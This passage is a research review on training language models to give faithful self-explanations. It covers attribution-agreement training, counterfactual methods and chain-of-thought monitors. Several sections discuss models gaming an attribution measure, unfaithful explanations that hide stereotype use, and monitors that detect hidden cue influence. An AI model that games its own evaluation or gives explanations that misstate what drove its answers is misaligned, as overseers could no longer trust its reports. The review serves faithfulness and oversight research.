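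Admoni and colleagues also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the highest-ranked explanations without using the rejected ones. For the 8B model on ECQA with LIME, this lowered the average score from 0.182 to 0.107 when the tuned model both answered and explained, and to 0.114 when it only explained. They conclude that the contrast with rejected explanations is essential. However, their DPO setting also kept the tuned model unusually close to the original, and the lack of this constraint in supervised fine-tuning could explain the drop equally well.

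The method did not clearly work on Qwen2.5 7B, a model from another family. On ECQA, the worst explanation's score rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087 and the best explanation's from 0.3698 to 0.3702, while the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Admoni and colleagues say the trends hold, but the median fell by more than 20 times as much as either of the other scores rose.

### Other datasets and other attribution methods

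The gains carried over to questions from other datasets. After training on ECQA, the 8B model's average score with LIME rose from 0.195 to 0.216 on CODAH and from 0.118 to 0.135 on ARC-Challenge when the tuned model both answered the questions and explained its answers. When it only explained the original model's answers, its score on CODAH was 0.183, lower than before training.

Accuracy fell more on these datasets than on the one used for training, from 81.3% to 77.7% on CODAH and from 76.2% to 73.9% on ARC-Challenge. The claim that the method improves agreement without degrading accuracy is therefore fair for the training dataset but too strong for the others.

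The gains did not carry over to another attribution method. The most informative case is the 3B model on ECQA, whose score rose by 0.052 when layer integrated gradients was used for both the training pairs and the scoring. When Admoni and colleagues used LIME to score a model trained this way, the average was 0.192, versus 0.194 for the original model. Even if noise in LIME had halved the gain, about 0.026 should have remained, well above the standard error of about 0.006.

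This fits their view that the two methods capture different notions of importance, but it would also happen if training fitted the model to quirks of the method that supplied the scores.

### Whether the model gamed the measure

Admoni and colleagues reply that their training did not exploit such quirks. They trained on Spearman correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, by as much as 92.8%. They argue that exploiting a method's noise would have worsened a measure they had not trained on.

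This reply is weak because both measures use the same two attribution lists, so anything that distorts the lists can raise both scores. In the invented example below, training changes only how much the explanation depends on "choose", a word from the fixed instructions. PSCB doesn't exclude such words.

| Prompt word | Answer | Explanation before training | Explanation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
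| "sails" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "calm" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "choose" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Spearman correlation rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and cosine similarity from 0.54 to 0.92, although the explanation still depends far more on "calm" than on "sails". Because cosine similarity also improves, the gain isn't limited to rank agreement, but it may still depend on LIME.

The 92.8% increase is from about 0.011 to 0.021, for the worst explanations of the 3B model on ECQA. For the 8B model with LIME, average cosine similarity on ECQA rose from 0.0805 to 0.0810 when the tuned model wrote only the explanations, and to 0.0972 when it also wrote the answers, so nearly all of the gain came from changing the model that answered. But with layer integrated gradients, using the tuned model only for explanations raised the average from about 0.012 to 0.017.

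None of this proves that the model gamed the measure. A better test would be to replace the words that matter most for each answer and check whether this lowers the explanation's log-probability more after training than it did before. If it does, the explanation has become more dependent on those words, regardless of which attribution method produced the training pairs.

### Changing the answers instead of the explanations

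When the tuned model produces both the answer and the explanation, agreement can rise because the explanations change or because the answers come to depend on different words. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model state rules for when it would refuse a request. Training the explanations made the rules more accurate, and another model using them to predict refusals went from 36% to 92% correct. Training the behavior instead made the model follow its rules, and its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

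Either change can be useful, but only changing the explanation gives a better account of what the model was already doing. A bank that wants to know why its current model rejects applicants won't find out by training the model to reject them for different reasons.

Using the tuned model only as an explainer keeps the original answers, but the answer attribution then comes from the original model and the explanation attribution from the tuned one. High agreement shows that two slightly different models drew on similar words, which is weaker evidence than agreement within one model. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that their method achieves only approximate self-consistency for this reason. Recomputing the attributions throughout training would help, but they think it would take too much computation and might be unstable.

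A tuned copy of a model can still explain the original well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3 8B's answer would change without the hint. A tuned copy of Qwen3 8B got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 8.9% for Qwen3 8B before tuning. The copy's advantage over Llama suggests that similarity to the original helps. But the copy was trained on measured effects on the original model, whereas Admoni and colleagues used the ranking of a noisy estimate.

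### Training on measured effects

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 change the input, record whether the answer changes, and train the model to report the result in its explanation. The simplest is *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025), which finds the word whose redaction most lowers the probability of the model's answer, then trains the model to name that word. An explanation passes the test if redacting the named word changes the answer.

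On a sentiment task, the pass rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for a 7B model from 2023 and from 14.0% to 25.5% for its 13B version. On news topics, the 7B model's rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. The rates are low partly because a single word rarely decides an answer. Even the words used as training targets passed only 34.2% of the time for the 7B model on the sentiment task.

This was supervised fine-tuning, so the poor result from Admoni and colleagues doesn't show that supervised training can't work. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave models questions with added information, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a model gave the suggested answer, they asked it the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the same answer appeared at most once, and as not influential if the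 answer appeared at least three times. They then trained the model to end its reply by naming the information it had relied on, or writing "none".

Training raised Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Training on shuffled labels gave 0.50, so the gain came from the labels, not from learning the format. Three other small open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Eleven frontier models without this training, including GPT-5.5, scored 0.50 to 0.66 on a larger set of questions.

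Part of the gain requires little knowledge of the model, because a rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would score 0.76 to 0.89. This rule performs at chance on the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion. On these, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned to distinguish some answers that depended on the suggestion from those it would have given anyway.

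*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses reinforcement learning to reward an explanation for mentioning an inserted word only if the word changed the answer. With randomly chosen words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. Supervised training to answer "yes" or "no" about a word's influence also worked, but it didn't make the models mention influential words in their explanations. Models therefore seem to need training on the explanations themselves.

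The labels in this study came from the models before training. As a model changes, a word that once altered its answer may stop doing so. The researchers warn that some of the gain may come from the model's answers shifting toward the old labels.

Similar training can improve the reasoning that much larger models write before answering. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that let another model predict what the answer would be if a cue, such as a professor's opinion, were removed. On pairs of sentences like those in *e-SNLI*, a monitor reading the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3% after training. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points.

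These methods often work on new datasets but work much less well on new kinds of influence. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on user suggestions alone, its balanced accuracy for information from tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. In the reinforcement learning study, training on random words gave a correlation of at most 0.178 on stated opinions. Hase and Potts improved a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's detection score for cues in favor of an answer from 34% to 72%, but its score for cues against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. Their training made predictions only about 2 points more accurate for general variations of a question.

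A model can therefore learn to report the influences in its training data and still miss others. Training on several kinds of information helps. Zhou and colleagues got better transfer with four kinds than with one.

### Keeping a check outside the training

A measure becomes less useful for finding false explanations once a model has trained on it. Suppose half of a model's explanations are false. If 30% of the false ones and 70% of the true ones have high agreement, an explanation with high agreement has a 30% chance of being false. If training raises both rates to 90% without making more explanations true, that chance rises to 50%, the same as for any explanation the model gives.

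Ferreira et al. found that training a model on a measure that ignores what caused its answers can make its explanations less faithful. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose a pronoun in sentences that mentioned a profession, and instructed it not to use stereotypes. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotypical answer only when the profession was visible and the explanation didn't mention that the model had used a stereotype. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% after DPO with preferences from a reward model that was given only the text.

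They then replaced the profession with a neutral word and ran the model again. If the answer changed, they added an admission of bias to the response before the reward model scored it. Two versions of this rule lowered the share of unfaithful explanations to 10.7% and 12.3%. The benefit was less consistent on mathematics problems whose solutions were in the prompt. For those problems, the share was 24.8% originally, 27.2% after ordinary DPO, and 28.3% or 23.6% with the added information.

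Training against real changes in the answer is safer than training against an attribution score, because rerunning the model measures its behavior directly instead of estimating it. But this training can still make the rest of the reply unreliable. After Zhou and colleagues trained a model this way, its final line contradicted an earlier draft of that line in 26% of the replies whose reasoning included a draft, up from 2%. When the stakes are high, they advise rerunning the model with each piece of information removed in turn, instead of relying on the model's statement.

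Anyone who trains a model on attribution agreement should evaluate it with a different test, such as replacing inputs and rerunning the model, and should not use that test or its results in training.
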